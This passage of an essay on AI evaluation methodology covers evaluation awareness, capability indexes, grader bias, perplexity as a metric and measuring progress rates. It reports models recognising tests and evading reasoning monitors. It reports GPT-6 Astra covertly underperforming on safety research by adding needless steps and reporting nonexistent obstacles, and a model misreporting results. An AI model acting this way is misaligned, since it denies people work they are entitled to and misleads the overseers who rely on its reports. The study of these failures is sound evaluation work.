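| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. That effect matters more than the awareness itself, because a model could notice every test and still behave as usual, and its results would then be fine.

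The figures also describe audits of behaviour, so they can't be applied to tests of ability. A model can easily tell that a GPQA Diamond question comes from an exam, but knowing this doesn't give it the answer. For most capability scores, awareness of being tested probably matters less than contamination or cheating. It matters more when a model has a reason to behave differently, as it might in a test of dangerous skills. Awareness can raise a capability estimate if the model tries harder, or lower it if the model holds back. In a test of good behaviour, the main worry is that awareness makes the model look better than it is.

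Anthropic says its models' awareness of being tested makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. Help Net Security reports that the company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and interpretability research.

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that became active when a situation looked fake, and turned them down. The model then mentioned being tested much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. This method gives better evidence than counting how often a model says it suspects a test, because it shows how behavior changes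 when the suspicion is suppressed. But researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found, so some awareness may remain.

OpenAI tries to make the test look like real use. It takes past conversations between users and an older model and has the new model write the last reply, a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when the company compared a simulation of GPT-5.5 with that model's real traffic, the estimated rates of bad replies were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The method works well for common faults in chat, but it can't show what a model would do with a new ability that nobody has yet asked it to use.

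It isn't necessarily reassuring when a model says less often that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said this far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without saying so. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra, and is also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Nobody yet has a reliable way to count how often a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

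### Underperforming on purpose

A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it can, which lowers the estimate of its ability. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report gives two broad reasons a model might do this. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it might want to improve its chances of release or escape closer monitoring. A person could also instruct it to do badly.

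The clearest measured case of hidden underperformance comes from OpenAI's November 2026 study of GPT-6 Astra. Researchers had noticed that Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps to safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project about sabotage by models, then progressed quickly after switching to another model.

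*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how OpenAI tested Astra on pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair was technically the same, but the names, comments and documentation presented one task as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. Astra met 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety version and 16% on the other. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. The safety version therefore understated what Astra could do on these tasks by more than a third.

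OpenAI then removed different groups of runs to see what might explain the six-point gap.

| Runs included | Gap in criteria met |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a plan to hide the reduced help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A monitor looking for a stated decision to hold back would have missed most of the gap. Nearly all of the gap was in runs where Astra had expressed some ethical doubt, even briefly. That fits OpenAI's preferred explanation that Astra was too cautious about work that looked risky. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence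 decisions about its release, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

When OpenAI subtracted the changes that one training dataset had made to the network, Astra did better on the safety tasks and the gap disappeared. The original 10% was therefore very unlikely to be the limit of Astra's skill.

This weakens an older check, which is to read a model's reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. METR used an AI reviewer to read GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model was probably not underperforming strategically (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because models sometimes state their plans there. But in most of the Astra sessions that first worried OpenAI's staff, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

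A safety assessor should therefore distrust a low score on a dangerous task more than one on a harmless task. Running the same task under a harmless description, as OpenAI did, is a good test where possible. This is much harder in fields like biology, where a dangerous task is often recognisable however the tester words it.

### Graders

Graders can score work too high or too low. AI judges tend to overrate work that looks finished, while checking programs can reject a correct solution that the programmer hadn't expected.

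If a grader wrongly accepts a fraction f of bad work and wrongly rejects a fraction m of good work, a model whose true success rate is t will get a score of

score = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

A tester can estimate f and m by having people mark a random sample of the same work, then solve for t. On the Remote Labor Index, the automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted 6.25%. If the judge never rejected good work, it must have accepted about 12% of the bad work. With the same error rates, it would accept about 49% of Fable 5.2's projects, compared with the 41.3% that people accepted. The judge's leniency would therefore nearly triple the weaker model's score but raise the stronger one's by less than a fifth, making the two look closer than they are. But f changes from model to model, so testers have to repeat the human check for each new model.

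Some graders give longer answers higher scores. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, a longer answer has more chances to meet the marking criteria. OpenAI now corrects for this by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers.

| Model | Average length in characters | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
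| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

Without the correction, the much older model appears to be nearly nine points better. The size of the correction is a judgement, since some long answers contain information a patient needs. On HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, the correction is smaller and doesn't change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 falls from 57.2 to 51.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 64.1 to 60.5.

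Changing the judge can also change the scores of the same answers, as Costa notes. A rise in scores between two versions of a leaderboard may therefore come from a new judge. The simplest safeguard is to have the new judge mark the old answers.

Human graders make mistakes too, particularly when they rely on a model's account of its own work. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice read the model's description of them and assumed the grader was faulty. But the grader was right, and the model had misreported the numbers in its code.

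### Developers and outside testers

Developers run many of the published tests of their own models. This usually raises the estimate, because a developer can choose a favourable harness and leave out tests on which its model did badly. For example, Google DeepMind reports 75.8% for one of its models on the 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects scores. That is about 11 points above the estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra, but DeepMind ran the test in its own harness with a five-hour limit, so some of the gap may come from the set-up.

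An outside score can be too low if the tester's harness limits the model, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model can also score very differently in two products from the same developer. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% in Codex (16 of 101 tasks) and 7.9% in ChatGPT (8 of 101).

Developers don't always overstate how well their models compare with competitors'. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reported a higher score for GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI did. When scores differ like this, readers should check the test conditions before suspecting dishonesty.

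Several outside scores are weaker evidence than they seem if they all come from the same tester. In Costa's audit of the public record up to August 2026, METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 measurements. Those 52 use the same tasks and estimates of human time, so a fault in either would affect them all. The audit covers a selected sample of models and results, but it shows that a long list of scores may include few independent checks.

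Outside testers also depend on developers for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says this didn't alter its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* points out that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released. METR's findings may therefore slightly overstate what customers got. Its report also cites results from Anthropic's internal research benchmark, so the outside assessment rests partly on scores that only Anthropic has seen in full.

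## Combining many tests into one index

There are dozens of test scores to compare, and different models lead on different tests. A capability index combines these scores into one number. Artificial Analysis averages them using weights it chooses, while Epoch AI fits a curve to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure based on how well a model predicts text, which needs no benchmarks.

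### Averaging with chosen weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. If s is a model's score on a test and w is that test's share of the total, then

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the shares for version 5.0.1, which the company introduced in November 2026.

| Category | Test | Share |
|---|---|---|
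| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% |
| | CritPt, hard subset (physics problems) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, avoiding wrong guesses | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% |

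Claude Fable 5.2 leads this version with 65 points. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second with 62, according to thezvi.

The shares reflect a judgement about which abilities matter, and someone with other needs could reasonably choose different shares. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% and Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. At a 5% share, that difference gives Gemini a 2.75-point advantage on the index. A law firm that can't tolerate confident errors might prefer a 20% share, which would raise the advantage to 11 points. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for law, health care, finance and other fields, each with its own weights.

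### Three versions in about a week

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index twice in about a week, and Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra disappeared. The scores come from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

| Version | Main changes | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped GPQA Diamond | 57 | 55 |
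| 4.3 | moved to a harder Terminal-Bench, replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA | 53 | 53 |

Both models were unchanged, but their totals fell, mainly because harder tests replaced easier ones. In June, GPQA Diamond made up 6% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a model that scored 95% on it got 5.7 points from a test that no longer separated the strongest models. GDP.pdf entered with a 10% weight but added only 2.6 points to Fable 5.1's total and 3.3 to Astra's, because a task earns credit only when the answer meets every criterion.

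The models tied at 53 because their different strengths happened to cancel out. The table shows three of the tests in version 4.3. Artificial Analysis currently converts an AA-Briefcase rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a 100-point Elo lead adds 5 points on that test.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Share | Effect on Fable 5.1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 1662 Elo | 1562 Elo | 15% | +0.75 points |
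| GDP.pdf | 26.2% | 33.2% | 10% | −0.70 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.0% | 59.1% | 10% | −0.71 points |

Astra led by about 0.7 points on these three together, but Fable 5.1 made up the difference elsewhere, such as on a test of scientific programming. If AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf had swapped shares, Astra would have gained another 0.6 points and might well have come first.

There is no sign that Artificial Analysis picked the tests to help OpenAI. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it had been preparing a larger revision for months and brought parts of it forward because models were improving fast. It also wanted more private tests, which are harder for developers to game, and their share of the index rose from 20% to 45% over the two changes. These are good reasons, but equally good ones could have led to different tests and a different winner. A lead of two or three points therefore shows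 little about which model is better in general.

The tied models also differed greatly in price, which their scores don't reflect. With both models at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis paid $7.63 per task for Fable 5.1 and $3.26 for Astra.

Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions of the index may differ because the tests changed, not only because the models did. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 when Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its grading models in August, and 51 on version 4.3 a month later. Fable 5.1 dropped from 66 in early September to 53 by version 4.3, so Fable 5.2's current score of 65 doesn't show that it is worse than Fable 5.1. VentureBeat reported that a new version in January also cut the top scores, from 73 to 50 or below.

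### A scale fitted to the scores

Another drawback of a weighted average is that a model needs a score on every test. Raschka's collection includes 87 models with a page on Artificial Analysis' site. Version 5.0 came out in October, and by November 2 only 15 of those models had a total for it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index can use whatever scores exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped logistic curve, like the one METR fits to task lengths:

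score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope, a, is larger when the tasks within the test are closer in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, whereas the score climbs slowly if they range from easy to very hard.

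The table shows what happens to a score when C rises by one unit.

| Score before | Score after, if a = 1 | Score after, if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 51% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.7% |

With a = 1, the same one-unit gain on the fitted scale adds 23 points to a score of 50% but only 3 points to a score of 95%. In a weighted average where the test has a 10% share, the first model would gain 2.3 index points and the second 0.3.

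The curve assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which isn't true of a test with faulty questions. At a score of 95%, a few bad questions could hide a whole unit of capability. But a nearly saturated test has little influence on the fit, because even a large change in C barely changes the predicted score.

Models that took several tests link models that never took the same one. Suppose an old model took only test 1, a new model took only test 2, and each scored 50%. A middle model took both, and scored 88% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. If a = 1 for both tests, the calculation goes like this:

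1. Call the difficulty of test 1 zero. The old model scored 50% on it, so its capability is also 0.
2. A score of 88% puts the middle model 2 units above test 1, so its capability is 2.
3. A score of 27% puts the middle model 1 unit below test 2, so the difficulty of test 2 is 3.
4. The new model scored 50% on test 2, so its capability is 3.

The new model is therefore 3 units ahead of the old one, and its expected score on test 1 is 95%. But this estimate depends on the middle model's scores. If its developer had trained it on questions like those in test 1, its 88% would be too high. That would make test 2 look harder than it is, which would overstate the new model's ability.

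Epoch reduces this risk by using many links. For the paper, the researchers fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer tests. About four fifths of the possible pairs of model and test had no score. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

Many different scales fit the scores equally well. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every a. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving one test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

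The public index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. On a test with a slope of 1, a lead of one index point means a score at most about one percentage point higher, and this maximum is larger on a steeper test.

Epoch AI gave these values in its table of early September 2026.

| Model | Index | 90% interval |
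|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |

The top four models' intervals overlap almost completely, so their order means very little. In an earlier table from Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Fable 5 scored 161.0. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the lead, and thezvi reports that they are level.

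The scale is least certain at the top. When a test is new and every model does badly on it, the researchers have little evidence of how hard it is, and they think their method probably overestimates its difficulty.

A value such as 162 has no obvious meaning, so the researchers compared their estimates with METR's time horizons. A model's capability on the fitted scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. Their formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

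horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives about three hours for GPT-5. METR's own estimates were 2.3 hours on the first version of its test and 3.6 hours on the next, so the estimates agree well, at least for models of that generation.

### A scale with a human reference

Epoch's index compares models only with one another. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adapted its method in *FrontierCS 2* to include a human standard. They built 48 computer-science tasks, nearly all from published papers. For each paper, they deleted the code containing its main contribution and asked an agent to write a replacement within five hours. They set thresholds based on the original code's performance, and the agent passes only if its code meets all of them, including on cases the agent hasn't seen.

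For each run, the fit uses which thresholds the agent met and how far its overall score was above or below that of the authors' code. Ten points on the index equal one unit in the logistic formula, and the model Kimi K2.7's score is set to zero. A task's difficulty is the index value at which an agent would pass it half the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It passed 58% of its runs, and the median task is about as hard as it can handle. This is much more informative than "162 points" because it means an agent at that level has roughly even odds of matching or beating a typical piece of published research code when told which part to rewrite.

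The same weaknesses remain, though. Each agent ran each task once, and the intervals separate only agents whose scores are far apart. The ranking also depends on the budget per run, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leading when it is very small and Opus 5.5 when it is large.

### Perplexity

Language models work by giving each possible next token a probability. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of two tokens:

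- Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, so its perplexity is 1 / √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4.
- Model B gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, so its perplexity is 1 / √(1/2 × 1/2) = 2.

Model A's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Model B's equals that of a choice between two, so Model B predicts better.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he also wants them to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody would cross until people can better understand and monitor AI. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in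 control of the future*, calling perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ.

Perplexity has some advantages over an index. It needs no exam questions, graders or agent harness, and it has no fixed maximum score that models will soon reach. Developers measure it on the base model, before they train the model to follow instructions or refuse requests, so safeguards don't distort it. It also reflects gains that a limit on computing power would miss, since a developer can lower perplexity by using the same chips more efficiently. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers it a much better basis for limits than computing power.

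But perplexity can miss large improvements. thezvi points out that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 is 27 points ahead. Nearly all of that improvement must have come after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to teach it to reason step by step and use tools.

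Comparing perplexity across developers is also difficult, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a short passage an overall probability of 1/16. If one divides it into four tokens and the other into two, their perplexities are 2 and 4, although they predicted the passage equally well. Averaging per character instead of per token would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use and keep it out of their training data.

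Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculated its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer that had reached the limit on perplexity could still make its models far more capable without changing pretraining, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

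Kaplan's argument is stronger if perplexity is to be the main limit. Altman and Brockman want to use it alongside other evaluations, but those would have to cover everything that happens after pretraining, and they bring back the problems of harnesses, cheating and saturation. Perplexity is still useful for companies to publish because it shows whether pretraining is improving, which benchmark scores can't show separately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

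### What one number hides

An index is good for putting models in a rough order. Fable 5 is 36 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's scale, and no sensible choice of tests would reverse that order. An index can also reveal unusual results, because the fitted formula predicts each model's score on each test. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Specialised training probably explains these differences. An unexpectedly high score can also be a sign of contamination, so evaluators can use such scores to decide where to try fresh questions.

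An overall score can't show what a model is good at. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26 points on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, with about 41 for knowledge work and 13 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score but twice the science score.

An index also doesn't show how good a successful result was. In one FrontierCS 2 task, agents had to improve a system for looking up database entries privately. Muse Wonder 1.0, a Meta model, borrowed a technique from disk storage and cut the data sent per lookup far more than any other agent that passed. GPT-6.1 Sol cut it much less but scored slightly higher. Mang and colleagues noticed that Muse Wonder had the better idea only when they read the code.

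GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are tied at the top of Epoch's index, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable when Epoch's staff marked both models' work on office tasks. Both results can be right if the office tasks draw on abilities that count for little in the index. For example, if benchmark scores depended 90% on problem-solving and 10% on judgement, while office work depended equally on both, two models could tie on the index even though the one with weaker judgement did worse at office work.

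| | Model F | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 78 | 82 |
| Judgement | 86 | 50 |
| Index | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Office work | 82 | 66 |

On the index, a 4-point lead in problem-solving makes up for a 36-point deficit in judgement, but in office work it falls far short of doing so. The real models seem to differ in much the same way, since users praise Astra's work on very hard problems but complain that it misunderstands what they want. Most benchmarks spell out the task, so this fault rarely lowers a model's score.

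Grading may widen the gap. thezvi suspects that Astra is particularly good at producing work that AI graders score highly. AI judges at least partly determine the scores on AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and GDP.pdf, which together make up 35% of the Artificial Analysis index. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three developers so that no model benefits much from a judge in its own family. That won't help if all three judges overlook the same faults, and Epoch's human graders may have caught faults that AI judges miss.

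Some of the 17-point gap could also be luck, because Epoch's set of office tasks is small. The leading models' index values are uncertain too, by about three points either way. But someone choosing between these two models for unsupervised office work should still give the gap more weight than the tie, because the office tasks are much closer to that work than most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index.

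## Measuring how fast capability is changing

One good measurement can show how capable a model is, but a rate of change needs comparable measurements from at least two dates, and acceleration needs at least three. Errors also matter more for rates, especially over short periods. Leading models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index are uncertain by about three points either way, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by about four if the errors are independent. If two models came out a year apart and differ by 14 points, the true gain is probably between 10 and 18. If they came out three months apart and differ by 3.5 points, the measured rate is still 14 points a year, but the true rate could be anywhere from a small decline to 31 points a year.

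Measuring the rate of progress also requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in capability. Benchmark scores may not be such a scale, because nobody knows whether going from 10% to 20% takes as much improvement as going from 80% to 90%.

### One benchmark, four rates

The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, was 2.5% in October 2025, 16.1% about eight months later and 41.3% about four months after that. The table shows the monthly rate of progress on four scales, and what the score would be in March 2027 if the latest rate continued for another four months. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Epoch AI and METR use this scale when they fit S-shaped curves.

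| Scale | First eight months | Next four months | Change in pace | Score in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 1.7 a month | 6.3 a month | 3.7 times as fast | 67% |
| Fall in the failure rate | 1.9% a month | 8.5% a month | 4.6 times as fast | 59% |
| Rise in the log-odds of success | 0.25 a month | 0.32 a month | 1.3 times as fast | 72% |
| Growth in the success rate | 26% a month | 27% a month | steady | 106% |

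So the same three scores show either a dramatic acceleration or none, depending on the scale. The trend in the last row can't continue for long, since no model can complete 106% of the projects, but it may still describe the past year well. Percentage points suit a client with many similar projects, because each extra acceptable result is worth about the same to them. Log-odds are better for comparing models on tests of different difficulty.

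The scores are also too uncertain to support fine distinctions. The best agent's 2.5% at launch was six projects out of 240. Growth in the first period would have been 24% a month if it had completed seven, and 29% if it had completed five. A difference of one project could therefore change a slight speed-up into a slight slowdown.

The testing conditions also changed. The July tests used a better harness than the launch tests, and the November score came from Anthropic. If Fable 5 would have scored only 12% in the launch harness, then better models raised the success rate by about 22% a month in the first period, and the harness accounted for the rest of the growth.

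### The missing scale

Critics of trend charts argue that no measure of AI capability has a scale with equal steps. A score measures how well a model does on one set of questions, and the mix of easy and hard questions determines how much a model must improve to gain each extra point. The score is also only a rough proxy for what people care about, such as doing good research. A higher score is still evidence of a better model, but comparing the sizes of two gains requires the score to track the underlying ability almost exactly.

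This problem probably applies to METR's time horizons too. Although two hours is twice as long as one, a model with twice the 50% horizon is probably not twice as capable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later, had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe.

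A more plausible explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder. A schoolchild might need months of study to solve a problem that takes a mathematician an hour, but few people would call the mathematician hundreds of times as intelligent. If time and difficulty are related this way, steady gains in ability would make the horizon double at regular intervals.

Epoch's index and the horizon chart show nearly the same progress, though the index makes it look much calmer because it rises in roughly a straight line. Under the formula that links the two, a rise of 14 index points a year means the horizon doubles about every 117 days, close to what METR found from its own tasks. We have no more reason to treat equal steps on the index as equal gains in capability than equal steps on the horizon. The size of the index's steps depends on the assumption that scores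 follow a logistic curve of the same basic shape on every test, and other S-shaped curves can fit the data about as well.

People who fit trends can reasonably reply that a forecaster can predict a test score without knowing how it relates to true capability, and can check the prediction later. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value back into expected benchmark scores. Dollars and accepted projects are also units that matter to someone, whether or not they measure intelligence.

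Time lags between models don't depend on the size of the scale's steps. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model from July 2026, has an index value of 156.2, the same as GPT-5.3 Codex, which set the record in February. Luna would still be five months behind GPT-5.3 Codex if the scale were stretched or squeezed.

Measured acceleration depends on the scale used, because early and late models cross different parts of it. If the steps near the top represent smaller gains than those lower down, steady improvement will look like a speed-up. Anyone who claims that AI is improving twice as fast as before therefore has to specify the measure, because the claim may be false on another equally reasonable one.

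### Epoch AI's trend and the break in 2024

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, first appeared in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Using its index data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another to 10 record-setting models without reasoning, starting with GPT-4. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

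The slower rate depends heavily on one year in which the best value barely rose. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a value of 126.2, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, the best value for a model without reasoning rose by 11 points, most of the way to the reasoning models' rate. Faster progress may therefore have begun before reasoning models arrived, although the older values are uncertain by several points.

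Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had tested for a break more formally in the spring. The researchers used four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score, and a score from WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. They then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months from earlier data.

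On every measure except WeirdML, progress had clearly sped up. Overall, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the line for other models. But several curves that steepen continuously also fitted well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, but that test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the researchers could have missed a change in pace.

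The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence if they share a fault. Many new mathematics and reasoning tests appeared in 2024, just as developers began training models for those subjects. The newer tests also distinguish more sharply between similar models. METR's collection moves from very short tasks to longer ones at about the level models had reached by 2024. These changes could have made all three curves steeper even if models were improving no faster than before.

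WeirdML is a single test with no such change partway through, and its results show no speed-up. Epoch suggests another possible reason for this, that developers haven't trained their models for the test's restricted conditions. The data fit both explanations. The evidence for a speed-up is strongest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and it may not extend to other work.

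### METR's doubling time

Poleg, who charts results from 26 models, finds that METR's horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 and about every 188 days over the whole record. At the recent rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold each year, compared with a little less than fourfold at the long-run rate.

A long record reduces the effect of one bad measurement. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the horizon doubled every 136 days on average. Using the low or high end of Mythos Preview's confidence interval, 8.5 or 55 hours, changes that average only to 156 or 113 days. Over a few months, the same kind of error is too large to allow a useful estimate of the rate. The interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from no gain over Opus 4.5 to more than three doublings in ten weeks. For this reason, Lee wrote in April that the apparent acceleration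 of the previous few months might be a statistical artefact.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on Epoch's trend, while Anthropic's version of Epoch's index showed about six months of progress in two. Anthropic's version probably gives more weight to programming and agent tasks. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the faster progress were chance and an unusually large training run, which would have brought gains sooner, but at a pace Anthropic couldn't sustain.

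METR's autumn figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours. If that figure is comparable with the one for Mythos Preview, the increase would be a doubling in a little over four months, in line with the trend since 2023. But METR changed the tasks between the two measurements, so the match could be a coincidence.

On real research tasks, the growth rate depends greatly on how reliable the agent has to be. Fitting METR's curve to the success rates that OpenAI published for its agents on tasks of two to eight hours gives these horizons:

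| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew only slightly more slowly than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are rough, because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, but they are consistent with Naam's complaint that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends on its own test, but someone who assumed the same about OpenAI's work would have badly overestimated how quickly its agents were becoming dependable.

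### What can create a false trend

A new version of a test can change the measured rate even when the models stay the same. METR's estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when METR moved from version 1.0 to version 1.1 of its test. Costa compared seven models' horizons on both versions and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. That would shorten 165 days to about 137, so the new test probably accounts for most of the apparent speed-up.

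The long-run rate stayed at 196 days in a comparison by METR (2026). But METR reused the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them, so this is weak evidence that the two versions agree.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for its index, introduced on November 4, 2026, so subtracting a September value from a later November one isn't a reliable way to work out a rate of change.

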